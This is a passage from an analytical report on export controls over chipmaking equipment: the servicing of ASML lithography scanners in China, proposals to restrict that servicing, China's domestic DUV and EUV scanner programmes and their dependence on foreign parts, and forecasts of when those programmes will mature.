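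This calculation is crude, and a real production line would need more scanners. But it suggests that China has many times the lithography capacity its current AI chips require, and that yield, memory chips and other equipment limit production of those chips more than lithography does. That weakens the case for restricting service as a way to reduce AI chip production quickly. The fleet could lose half its output and still have enough good machines for Huawei, provided those machines were in the fabs that make Huawei's chips.

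### What wears out, and who can fix it

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. In 2023 ASML had more than 1,600 employees in mainland China, 12 warehouses and logistics centres, a training centre and a repair centre. Shen told TMTPost that customers often call ASML's staff at two or three in the morning, because every minute a scanner is idle costs the fab money.

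Some parts of a scanner wear out on a fairly predictable schedule. The laser uses up its gases, and an engineer eventually has to replace the laser itself. According to 虎嗅网, parts for the lenses and the wafer stage also have fixed replacement cycles. The machine needs regular recalibration because a drift of a few nanometres reduces the share of working chips. Its software needs updates as the fab adjusts its process.

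Chinese fabs can already do some of the daily maintenance, but they still depend heavily on ASML to calibrate the core modules, diagnose difficult faults and repair or replace major parts. ASML is better placed to do this work because it has the design documents and can compare a fault with others from around the world, while a fab's engineers see only their own machines.

Many of ASML's engineers in China are Chinese. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field service engineers locally, and that toolmakers commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. If ASML had to leave, most of these people would stay, and the fabs could hire them at higher salaries. But the fabs would lose the specialists ASML sends from the Netherlands for the most difficult jobs.

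Parts would be a bigger problem than labour. A ban on ASML's services would not necessarily stop Cymer and Gigaphoton from supplying replacement lasers. ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese substitute, but gives no evidence that its lasers perform as well in an ASML scanner. Unauthorised vendors also sell parts made from leaked designs, and there is an active market in second-hand machines and refurbished parts. The AI Futures Project describes how China's EUV project obtained ASML parts by salvaging them from old machines and by going through chains of intermediaries that hid the buyer.

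Fabs could also take parts from one scanner to repair another. China has about 270 machines of the same model, which is an unusually large supply of donors, though they belong to several companies that might not want to share. Reusing parts would work well for electronics and stages, but less well for parts that wear out at the same rate in every machine. A used lens might also need careful adjustment before it performed properly in a different scanner.

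Service can also improve a machine. ASML says in *DUV lithography systems* that its upgrade packages can bring any NXT-series scanner up to the latest technology. Its service and upgrade business earned €8.2 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Concerned about upgrades, the US government in December 2024 restricted licences for software that could adapt DUV machines for multi-patterning. Without ASML's service, Chinese fabs would therefore lose future improvements as well as repairs.

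### Who may service the machines

The American ban on servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs dates from October 2022 and applies regardless of who made the equipment. According to McGuire, American toolmakers then stopped all their maintenance at those fabs, including remote support.

The Netherlands and Japan allow their companies to service equipment in Chinese fabs even if they would no longer let them sell it there. McGuire says that allied firms still have staff on site at advanced fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei.

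The United States has tried for years to restrict the servicing of chipmaking machines already in China. In April, Fortune (2024) reported that Washington was pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing machines there. By August the Dutch government seemed ready to comply in part. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected the government not to renew ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines and supply spare parts for them when the licences expired at the end of the year. The United States had reportedly threatened to act alone if the Dutch and Japanese did not act.

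It is unclear what happened to those licences, but servicing in general continued. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production*, a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in December 2025 that ASML was still servicing its machines in China. 虎嗅网 wrote in November 2026 that Dutch controls contain no general ban on service. If the Dutch government did refuse to renew the licences, the refusal would have affected only the newest models, which make up less than a tenth of the fleet in the count above.

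ASML needs US licences for some of its servicing in China because some of the items it supplies are American. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for licences to send items to the chipmakers SwaySure and SiEn, and also named its own Chinese repair subsidiaries as end users. The House Select Committee on the CCP reviewed applications of this kind and found that BIS had approved none of them. But most of ASML's exports to China leave from the Netherlands and need no American approval, so the lack of licences probably inconvenienced the two chipmakers without cutting them off.

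The Dutch government now openly opposes the servicing restrictions in the pending MATCH Act. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister told parliament in November 2026 that he would ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it became law. The Netherlands therefore seems unlikely to ban servicing voluntarily in the near future.

### General Prohibition 10

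McGuire proposes using General Prohibition 10, a section of the US export regulations, to restrict servicing by companies from allied countries without a new law. It forbids companies to service, use or otherwise deal with an item if they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. For example, if an unlisted company bought an American laser module and passed it to SMIC's most advanced fab without a licence, an engineer who knew this could not lawfully install or repair it.

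Normally a supplier has to know about a violation involving a particular item. McGuire wants BIS to issue guidance that covers whole fabs. In it, BIS would conclude that the Footnote 5 fabs on the Entity List have probably obtained equipment or parts illegally, or will probably make chips in violation of the rules. BIS could then require a licence from any company, in any country, that wanted to service the equipment there. An ally that introduced an equivalent restriction would be exempt. CNAS makes a similar legal argument and calls the basis for it "clear".

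It seems less clear that the rule covers legally purchased scanners. An immersion scanner that ASML shipped legally from the Netherlands in 2021 did not become illegal when its owner later smuggled in an American pump. The House Select Committee, which examined the toolmakers' sales in detail, did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. McGuire's second argument, about the chips a fab makes, could cover a legally purchased scanner, but it stretches a rule about a particular item to everything in the building. ASML could also argue that American law does not apply to a Dutch machine that the US government expressly exempted.

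The guidance might still work without a court settling these questions. ASML owns factories in the United States and depends on American suppliers, so it would be reluctant to test the government's interpretation. But a Chinese repair company that hired ASML's former engineers would have much less to lose. The guidance would also not cover unlisted fabs, although BIS could list more of them.

### Would the fleet degrade within a year?

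CNAS estimates that ending ASML's maintenance "would significantly degrade" China's fleet of immersion (DUVi) scanners "in just a year". This is the most specific published claim about what a service ban would achieve, but CNAS does not define "significantly". It could mean that half the machines would stop, or that all of them would keep running with somewhat worse overlay.

The estimate rests mainly on one unnamed expert, who told CNAS that ASML has to maintain its machines about every six months. At that rate, each machine would miss about two services over a year. CNAS also states that only ASML can provide this maintenance. It does not discuss stocks of spare parts, give failure rates or distinguish between models.

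Other publications offer little independent support for the six-month figure. The American Enterprise Institute repeats it, but its source is CNAS. ChinaTalk mentions unnamed experts who make a much stronger claim, that all the machines would be inoperable within a year, but its author doubts this and expects Chinese fabs to keep going. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't run its DUV scanners without ASML, but does not say how soon they would fail.

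ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues against ending service for the company's machines in China. At an event in November 2026 he said that if ASML stopped servicing them, someone else would take over immediately under another brand. 王 (2026), in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, reports that he cited ASML's peers as evidence, saying that fabs using their equipment were still running after losing the makers' service. He also argued that servicing the machines lets ASML learn about their condition, and that it would lose what control it has if it left.

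Fouquet knows the machines better than any think tank, but he also has a strong reason to call a ban futile. A Bank of America estimate reported by 虎嗅网 suggests that a complete ban on immersion sales and service in China would cost ASML 14–15 percent of its revenue. Fouquet didn't name the fabs or say how well their equipment was working.

The best evidence for his view comes, unexpectedly, from McGuire. SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line, lost all American technology and support, but McGuire writes that it has continued to operate, expand and improve its yields. He credits allied equipment and maintenance, which surely expl«part of this. But a fab also relies on American machines for etching, depositing films and inspecting wafers. About three years after the American engineers left, SMIC South must have been maintaining those machines, replacing them or getting help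 it was not supposed to have.

Parts may have reached SMIC South through other SMIC sites, which could still buy some American equipment legally. The House Select Committee found that between 2021 and 2024 BIS approved 110 of one toolmaker's 196 licence applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and 39 of another's 66. SMIC South was therefore less isolated than a fab would be under a complete ban.

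Lithography machines are also harder to replace than etching and deposition tools. Tokyo Electron competes directly with American companies in etching and deposition, and Chinese toolmakers are close to the level that advanced chips require. No comparable Chinese machine can replace a failed ASML scanner. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese firms planned to build about five immersion scanners in 2026, while ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year. SMIC South also kept its ASML engineers throughout, so its experience is weak evidence of how it would cope without them.

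On this evidence, the CNAS estimate is plausible for the most advanced production lines but stated too confidently for the fleet as a whole. Poor alignment does the most harm in multi-patterning, so yields at 7 nm could fall noticeably within a year while most of the other machines keep making 28 nm chips. Chinese fabs would probably respond by moving their best engineers and parts to the 7 nm lines, which the earlier calculation suggests need only a small share of the fleet.

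CNAS makes the better argument that this response would divert some of China's limited number of skilled lithography engineers from developing Chinese machines to repairing ASML's. But a ban would also give Chinese companies a guaranteed market for repair work and spare parts, and Fouquet warns that they would keep the skills they gained even if the policy later changed. The threat of a ban already creates some of this demand. An article carried by Euronext suggests that Chinese chipmakers may accept a weaker domestic scanner if the United States could later block service for a foreign one.

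Washington has been discussing a service ban in public since 2024, and the MATCH Act would give the allies another 150 days before a ban took effect. A careful fab manager would use that time to stockpile laser modules.

### What a rule on listed parts would miss

A rule that covered only listed parts would restrict some of this trade. ASML needs a licence to send new projection lenses for most of the immersion machines in China, because the Dutch and EU lists cover specially designed parts. But Zeiss may not need a licence to ship a lens for a 1970i or 1980i directly from Germany.

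The table compares the main things a Chinese fab needs from outside with what such a rule would cover.

| What the fab needs | Possible source without ASML | Would a listed-parts rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Projection optics | donor machines | yes, if specially designed for a listed scanner |
| Laser modules | Gigaphoton, Cymer, perhaps RSLaser | only if specially designed for a listed scanner |
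| Stage parts and sensors | donor machines, unauthorised vendors | often not, if ordinary equipment or older scanners use the same part |
| Pumps, cables and other generic parts | many suppliers | usually not |
| Calibration and fault diagnosis | former ASML engineers | no |
| Software updates | none of comparable quality | no, unless a separate rule covers software |

The largest omission from a control on parts alone is servicing work. An engineer who recalibrates a wafer stage in Shanghai may import nothing, yet may add more to the fab's output than a crate of new parts would. The US ban on servicing covers this work because it applies to people as well as goods, and a Dutch or Japanese ban would need to do the same.

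Parts already in China are another problem, because European export rules have much less influence over which machines they go into. A part needs an export licence when it leaves the Netherlands, and ASML had 12 warehouses and logistics centres in China by 2023. The repair centre in Beijing can also restore worn parts without importing complete replacements, and the House Select Committee cites news reports that ASML is upgrading it.

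Extending the rule to all subcomponents would cover generic parts and those that now escape the "specially designed" test. It would not cover calibration or software, and a licence requirement would achieve little if the Dutch government kept approving applications. For the machines already in China, restricting service at the most advanced fabs would probably do more than adding pumps and cables to a control list. Service restrictions would work best alongside controls on the few parts that those fabs can't get elsewhere, especially the optics.

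## Chinese-built lithography machines and their foreign parts

In 2026 Chinese companies began producing DUV immersion scanners, in small numbers and with some foreign parts. Chinese fabs are testing these scanners but still make their chips on ASML's. A separate Chinese project has built an experimental EUV machine, which generates light but, at last report, had not printed any wafers.

Almost all of this information comes from unnamed people or from companies promoting their own products. The companies also share staff, owners and an address, which makes it easy to count one machine twice.

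### The companies

SMEE was founded in 2002, when the Chinese state chose it to develop a dry scanner that uses 193 nm light. It fell well short, and the government started a new programme in 2008 to try again. According to the AI Futures Project, the only scanners SMEE has sold steadily are i-line machines, an older type that uses 365 nm light. SMEE earned about $50 million from a 248 nm model in the early 2010s, then dropped it for lack of demand. According to the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, SMEE claimed in May 2025 that its dry 193 nm scanner, the SSA600, had entered mass production. But SMEE had built the prototype in 2011, and the AI Futures Project describes the scanner's sales as negligible.

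SMEE has been announcing an immersion scanner for years. In June 2020 it promised to deliver a 28 nm machine in 2021 or 2022, but TrendForce says the news soon faded. In December 2023 a shareholder wrote online that SMEE had succeeded, then deleted the post. SMEE said at the SEMICON China trade fair in 2026 that the machine was in the final stage of customer validation, according to a post on the Chinese website East Money cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026).

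Most of SMEE's customers have used its scanners for chip packaging, which uses much coarser patterns than the chips themselves. In 2025 SMEE moved that business into a new company, AMIES, and kept the work on scanners for chip production. Customers want AMIES's machines, but the machines cannot print advanced chips.

The other line of development has ties to Huawei. SiCarrier, founded in 2021, makes many kinds of chip equipment, and its offshoot Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, makes scanners. The AI Futures Project describes SiCarrier as a Huawei spin-off, and former Huawei engineers reportedly staff both companies. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. But the same article describes Huawei as coordinating China's DUV work by investing in parts makers and persuading fabs to try their products.

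In July 2026, Reuters identified a third company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, as leading production of Chinese immersion scanners. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Aishengna was founded in August 2023, has registered capital of seven billion yuan (about $1 billion) and belongs to two state-owned shareholders. It has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, and shares a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng.

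The policy journal American Affairs divides Chinese toolmaking into a Huawei-led camp and a traditional one, which compete for money and influence. Aishengna looks like an attempt to combine them, at least for immersion scanners. But the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Yuliangsheng was building its own machine with SMEE's support. The two reports probably describe the same family of machines, though nobody has confirmed either on the record.

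### What the machines have shown

| Machine | Resolution | Overlay | Wafers per hour | Use in volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE SSA600 (dry, 193 nm) | 90 nm | not published | not published | SMEE claims mass production, but sales are negligible |
| SMEE SSC800/10 (dry, 248 nm) | 110 nm | 15 nm | not published | no, one government contract |
| SMEE SSA800 (immersion) | "28 nm" class | not published | not published | no, in customer validation according to SMEE |
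| Yuliangsheng/Aishengna (immersion) | "28 nm" class | not published | not published | no, in tests at SMIC and Huawei |
| EUV prototype, Shenzhen | no wafer exposed | none | none | no |

"28 nm" is again the name of a chip generation. An immersion scanner cannot print 28 nm features in one exposure, because the smallest it can print that way are about 36 nm.

The most reliable figures in the table are for one of the least advanced machines. In December 2025 China's science ministry awarded SMEE a contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a scanner that uses 248 nm light. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives its specification as 110 nm resolution and 15 nm overlay, and describes it as a useful guide to what SMEE can reliably make. ASML's best machine of this type prints 80 nm features. An overlay of 15 nm is good enough for simple chips but not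 for multi-patterning at 7 nm. SMEE may have better machines in development, but the contract suggests that in late 2025 it could not yet promise a paying customer performance close to that of ASML's best machines.

SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner since September 2025. The Financial Times compared the scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from around 2008, and reported that SMIC hoped to use the Yuliangsheng machine on a production line from 2027. According to an unconfirmed report in Tom's Hardware, Yuliangsheng had delivered three machines to fabs for testing by late 2025.

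Some accounts say SMIC is using the machine with multi-patterning to make 7 nm chips. The more recent Financial Times report, as TrendForce summarises it, says the current tests involve less complex chips and that advanced AI chips are the eventual goal. The scanner's ability to reach 7 nm "through multi-patterning" would not mean much, because any immersion scanner can do so on paper. The scanner's overlay determines how many of the chips would work, and nobody had disclosed its overlay as of August 2026.

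It is also unclear how many machines exist. Reuters, following an earlier report, gave a target of about five for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The Financial Times later wrote that Yuliangsheng expected to make 12 by the end of 2026. On July 29 Reuters said the first deliveries were planned for later in the year, but a day later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered five. The totals might differ because some include prototypes. On any of these counts, China's test fleet is small compared with the roughly 300 immersion scanners it has bought from ASML.

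Reuters revealed in December 2025 that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed the EUV prototype early that year. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the wider programme, which Huawei coordinates. People in the project said the machine would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. It generates EUV light but had not exposed a wafer as of August 2026, so there are no resolution or overlay figures to compare with ASML's.

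### Where the autumn "breakthroughs" came from

In autumn 2026 several headlines announced a Chinese breakthrough in lithography. They refer to different events, and some were not new.

The summary of Griessel's September 19 article, *China Has Made Its Biggest Breakthrough Yet In Homegrown Chip Manufacturing* (2026), credits Aishengna with EUV machines. Reuters had reported in July that the company makes DUV immersion scanners, which are a different and much older technology. Reuters relied on one unnamed person for the company's identity. Both articles trace back to The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, which cited two unnamed people in reporting that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun production.

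The Financial Times article of early September contains new reporting from several people familiar with Huawei's role. It is the source for the figure of 12 machines and for the claim that they contain foreign lenses.

In October Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told journalists that Chinese EUV lithography was in development, but he gave no timetable. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) takes his statement from the fan site Huawei Central. The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype of an EUV light source. According to Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026), its performance was far below what a commercial scanner needs. In November SMEE showed a new generation of scanners and said they were moving into volume production. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions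 gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) attributes the production claim to the company.

None of these announcements included production wafers from a named fab. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China had attracted attention some years earlier with a 193 nm machine, but that he had not heard of anyone using it in mass production. Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, said state-backed projects need to show results and can attract funding by publicising prototypes. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* gives a similar warning and notes that SMIC made its 7 nm chips on ASML's machines, not Chinese ones. These are good reasons to discount the company announcements, but they apply less to the July and September reports, whose sources also described delays, foreign parts and poor performance.

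### Which parts are Chinese

SMEE says that more than 90 percent of the key components in its scanners for chip production come from China. Langdao Silex gives the same figure for its light source. Even if both figures are right, they are a poor measure of dependence on foreign suppliers, because a scanner with nine Chinese subsystems out of ten could still be useless without an imported lens. The parts that Chinese companies still buy abroad, despite the pressure to replace them, are a better guide.

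A DUV scanner has tens of thousands of parts in roughly a dozen groups, and TNW reports that China lags in two of those groups, projection lenses and light sources.

The leading Chinese maker of **light sources** is Beijing RSLaser, in which Huawei's investment arm Habo has a stake. It has supplied lasers for SMEE's older scanners, and Chinese media report that it also supplies one for the 28 nm immersion machine. Some Chinese prototypes still use foreign light sources. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that "building a light source is easy" but that building one that runs stably at high power is difficult. No published test shows that RSLaser's lasers can run for months in a busy fab.

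The **projection optics** are further behind. Two people told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng's machines use lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss replied that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry insiders suggested the lenses could come from China's second-hand market. If both the sources and Zeiss are right, the most important part of China's most advanced scanner comes from ASML's supply chain.

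Huawei is trying to replace foreign projection lenses with Chinese ones. Habo and another Huawei-backed fund have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which the optics maker Castech spun off in 2022. A 2023 investment of about $15 million for 37 percent valued the whole company at roughly $40 million, less than the price of one immersion scanner. Zeiss has worked on these lenses for decades with far more money. Nothing published so far shows that Zhiqi has delivered a projection lens for a scanner.

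Much less is known about the **stages**, the **immersion hood** and the **position sensors**. The reports on the new machines name no Chinese supplier for these parts and give no figures for stage acceleration, defect rates or measurement accuracy. Since the Financial Times names only lenses and light sources as weak points, Chinese companies presumably make usable versions of the rest. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026), summarising The Information, says some unidentified critical components still come from Japan. These could be lasers, or encoders or bearings for the stages.

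The EUV prototype depends even more on foreign parts. It contains salvaged and second-hand ASML parts, as well as parts from Nikon and Canon equipment. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and try to rebuild them, and they receive bonuses when they succeed.

Several Chinese groups are developing their own EUV sources. Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, leads a group whose source turns 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into usable EUV light, while a commercial source needs about 5.5 percent. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts of EUV light with a different method. Tom's Hardware puts ASML's production sources at roughly 600 watts. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce the light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference, but that remains an academic project.

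| Subsystem | Chinese developer | Foreign part still in use | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV light source | Beijing RSLaser | foreign lasers in some prototypes | partly made in China | fair |
| DUV projection optics | Fujian Zhiqi Photonics | Zeiss lenses, probably second-hand | imported | fair, two unnamed sources |
| Stages | none named | unknown | probably made in China, at least in part | weak |
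| Immersion hood | none named | unknown | probably made in China | weak |
| Position sensors | none named | unknown, possibly Japanese | probably partly made in China | weak |
| EUV light source | Lin Nan's group, Harbin, Langdao Silex | parts from ASML machines | partly made in China | fair for laboratory results, weak for the prototype |
| EUV optics | Changchun Institute of Optics | parts from ASML, Nikon or Canon equipment | partly made or imported | weak |

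### Are the missing parts on the control lists?

Existing export controls mostly cover the Zeiss lens. If it comes from one of the ASML immersion models common in China, the Dutch or EU list covers it as a specially designed part, and exporting it from the Netherlands requires a licence. But that requirement does not stop one Chinese company from selling the lens to another, and the American rules on transfers within China rarely cover a German lens. Zeiss already sells only to ASML, which is stricter than any control list. Adding more parts to the list would therefore not restrict this lens any further.

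Salvaged lenses, however, can increase China's total capacity only if they come from broken machines or stocks of spares. Moving a lens from a working ASML scanner to a Chinese one leaves the number of working scanners unchanged, and the Chinese scanner is probably worse. Salvaged lenses also let Yuliangsheng's engineers test the other subsystems while they wait for a Chinese lens.

The light source is a better reason to go beyond the lists. If the Chinese scanner performs like the NXT:1950i, its overlay is probably worse than 2.40 nm, so even the looser Dutch and American limits would not cover it, and neither would a similar Japanese limit. A Japanese laser or encoder made for the scanner would then be an unlisted part, and Japan has no equivalent of the US control on toolmaking.

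A list of named buyers would help only if governments knew which companies to name. Aishengna existed for almost three years before Reuters identified it as a scanner maker. Restoring the American affiliates rule would not automatically cover Aishengna either, because its shareholders are Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of a Shanghai trust company, not SMEE.

For many parts in the EUV prototype, the problem is enforcement. Components specially designed for EUV scanners already need a licence for any buyer in China, and ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling them to anyone but ASML. The project used intermediaries to get around these restrictions. But some of the parts taken from older DUV equipment were never on a control list.

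The known gaps call for different remedies. For lenses, governments would have to monitor the second-hand market and account for ASML's spares and retired machines. For Japanese components, an end-use control like the American one would probably achieve more than adding entries to the control list. This conclusion depends on only two identified bottlenecks, and a good inventory of the parts in a Chinese scanner could change it.

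### Why a set of parts is not a scanner

The American Enterprise Institute would restrict whole machines first because they are hard to assemble. Even a toolmaker with every part would have years of work left.

One reason is that small errors add up across subsystems. Suppose that the lens, the wafer stage, the mask stage, the sensors and the wafer table each misplace the pattern by 1 nm, independently of one another. Engineers combine such errors by adding their squares and taking the root:

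total error = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 nm

If the toolmaker replaces the lens with a perfect one, the total drops only to 2.0 nm. To halve it, the toolmaker has to improve at least four of the five subsystems. This simplified example explains why a Zeiss lens does not give a Chinese scanner ASML's overlay.

The parts also have to work as one system. An engineer who puts an ASML lens, with all its actuators, into another machine has to work out how it behaves with a different laser and then write new control software. The stage needs similar work, because its vibrations depend on the frame that holds it. Some of this knowledge has never been written down, which is why China's EUV project hired so many experienced engineers from ASML.

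The rest of the learning takes place in a fab. Some faults appear only occasionally, or only after the scanner has run for weeks, so it has to print thousands of wafers before its makers discover them. When a wafer has a defect, someone must also work out whether the scanner or one of the hundreds of other process steps caused it. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese fabs may be worse at this than the leading companies that helped ASML, because they have less experience at the frontier and their low yields leave fewer good wafers to study.

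Until recently, Chinese chipmakers did not want to try domestic scanners. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that academics had tested the machines but no manufacturer had dared to switch one on in its fab. Fabs lose money when an unproven scanner ruins wafers, so they had little reason to help SMEE as long as they could buy from ASML. That makes the SMIC trial more significant than any of SMEE's announcements. Since the end of 2025, companies adding fab capacity in China have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, which should give the new scanners more customers.

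JP Morgan's analysts wrote in July 2026 that making a handful of immersion machines is not the same as making ones fit for high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability "over thousands of wafer runs". ASML's history with EUV supports this distinction. From 2006 it had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial, but commercial production with them began only in 2019. Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV but never turned it into a product.

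Chinese scanners could still matter even if they print fewer wafers than ASML's. If China builds the 20 machines planned for 2027 and each prints only a quarter as many wafers as an ASML immersion scanner, their combined output would equal that of five ASML machines. Huawei needs about four ASML machines to meet its 2026 target for AI chips if half the chips work, according to the rough estimate in the previous section. The slower machines would be good enough if their overlay allowed multi-patterning at a tolerable yield, but nobody outside the project can check whether it does.

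### Forecasts

| Date | Forecaster | DUV immersion | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Reuters' sources | – | working chips by 2030, against an official target of 2028 |
| March 2026 | Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | fully Chinese machines by 2030 | pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| June 2026 | AI Futures Project | 7 nm production at commercial scale in the mid-2030s | 5 nm production at commercial scale in the late 2030s |
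| September 2026 | UBS | high-volume production in 2028–2031 | unlikely before 2036 |
| October 2026 | experts quoted by Jo | – | doubt a viable machine within a decade |

The AI Futures Project has the most explicit method. It assumes that China will need as long as ASML and its customers did from a comparable starting point. It judges that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembles ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another eight years to ship the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, and TSMC began 7 nm production three years later. Adding eight or eleven years to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. A second calculation, which compares the whole industry's progress since 1988 with SMEE's since 2002, gives 2032 to 2038.

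For EUV, the same approach gives an estimate of 2037–2039, assuming the Shenzhen prototype is equal to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. That assumption seems generous to China, because ASML had machines it could send to customers, while the Shenzhen prototype had not exposed a wafer.

The DUV estimate may be too pessimistic at its upper end. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips on ASML's scanners, so it would not have to repeat all three years of TSMC's process development. The forecast also predates the reports of production in July 2026.

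UBS looks much more optimistic about DUV, but its forecast may not differ by much. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the bank's analysts put China roughly where ASML was in 2004, when it shipped its first immersion scanner. ASML had the NXT:1950i about five years later, so UBS's two to five years is close to ASML's own pace if the bank means machines for 28 nm chips. But ASML took eleven years from 2004 to reach the NXT:1980Di, and the same pace would put a Chinese equivalent in 2037. The UBS forecast therefore gives little reason to expect large numbers of Chinese 7 nm scanners by 2030.

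Optimists reply that China does not have to invent anything. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV source before settling on tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. They can also take apart ASML's DUV machines, hire its former staff or steal its designs. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML more than once. The state can pay for years of losses, and AI can already help with the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine needs. UBS adds that Chinese patents on light sources and lasers have increased sharply. Kwon Seok-joon, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, expects a "Chinese ASML" within a decade, although the headline of TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) gives an earlier date.

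Sceptics point out that Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf were world leaders before they worked on EUV, while many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university projects. A single weak subsystem can hold up the whole machine, and delays at Chinese suppliers already slowed production in 2026. Fabs also need photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the resist used with 248 and 193 nm light and have barely started on EUV resist, so a fab with a fully Chinese scanner could still depend on Japanese resist.

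For EUV the sceptics have the better case, because the official target of 2028 would require China to go from generating EUV light to making chips in three years, and ASML took more than a decade. For DUV immersion the optimists' case has improved since July. Chinese scanners could plausibly be in regular production of 28 nm chips by around 2030, and of 7 nm chips some years later. A working projection lens from Fujian Zhiqi, or yield and throughput figures from production at SMIC, would be a good reason to bring those dates forward, but another announcement that a machine is 90 percent Chinese would not.

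## Whether denying parts slows Chinese chipmaking

Supporters of a ban on parts expect it to push back the date at which Chinese scanners print advanced chips in volume. Their argument has five premises:

1. Chinese toolmakers need certain foreign parts.
2. Few companies supply those parts, and their governments can agree to stop them.
3. A ban reduces what actually reaches China.
4. With fewer parts, China makes advanced chips later or in smaller numbers.
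5. That delay outweighs the extra effort the ban provokes in China to replace the parts.

The evidence that Chinese toolmakers depend on foreign parts is fairly good. The evidence for the later premises is weaker, and much of what people cite for them concerns whole machines rather than parts.

### Do Chinese toolmakers need foreign parts?

Lenses and light sources are the known weak points of Chinese scanners. The evidence that Chinese toolmakers depend on foreign parts more widely is less direct, and comes mostly from how small the Chinese equipment industry still is.

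CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (late 2024) collected market data for all kinds of chipmaking equipment. The House Select Committee on the CCP gives a second set of figures.

| Year | Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market | Their share of the Chinese market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.3% | 6% | House Select Committee |
| 2023 | 3.2% | 14% | House Select Committee |
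| 2023 | 3.2% | 9.6% | CSIS |

The two figures for Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market in 2023, 14 percent and 9.6 percent, can't both be right unless they measure different things. If Chinese toolmakers sold almost everything at home, the higher share would mean that China bought 23 percent of the world's equipment that year, and the lower share would mean it bought 33 percent. The five largest foreign toolmakers earned about 25 percent of their revenue in China in 2022 and 39 percent in 2024, so the lower share fits better. The higher one may leave out purchases by foreign-owned fabs in China.

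On either count, the Chinese companies' share of the world market more than doubled in three years. Most of that growth was outside lithography. The figures stop in 2023, barely a year after the United States began to block parts for Chinese toolmakers, so they are very weak evidence of the ban's effect.

China's own targets point the same way. A government roadmap of 2015 set goals for equipment, which CSIS lists:

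| Target | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of equipment for 90–32 nm processes made in China | 2020 | almost certainly missed, given a 6% share of the whole market |
| 50% of 90 nm lithography machines made in China | 2020 | missed, since SMEE sold almost none |
| 30% of equipment for 20–14 nm processes made in China | 2025 | probably missed |
| Chinese production of immersion scanners | 2025 | late, with small numbers in 2026 |
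| Chinese production of EUV scanners | 2030 | open |

The investment research firm Bernstein reviewed the roadmap in September 2024 and expected China to beat its targets for designing and manufacturing chips but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. China has thus done better at making chips, for which it could buy foreign machines, than at building its own machines.

But a small market share shows only that Chinese machines are worse or less trusted, not that better parts would fix them. A toolmaker with every foreign part still has to make the parts work together. Toolmakers also don't always need the best parts. CSIS heard from industry sources that Chinese equipment for older chips had become more competitive, presumably with parts that were good enough.

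A list of the parts Chinese toolmakers buy abroad, and what happened when they could not get them, would show more about whether denying parts slows Chinese chipmaking than market shares can. The US government may not have such a list. The House Select Committee recommends regularly asking the equipment industry which components are critical, which suggests that officials do not already know.

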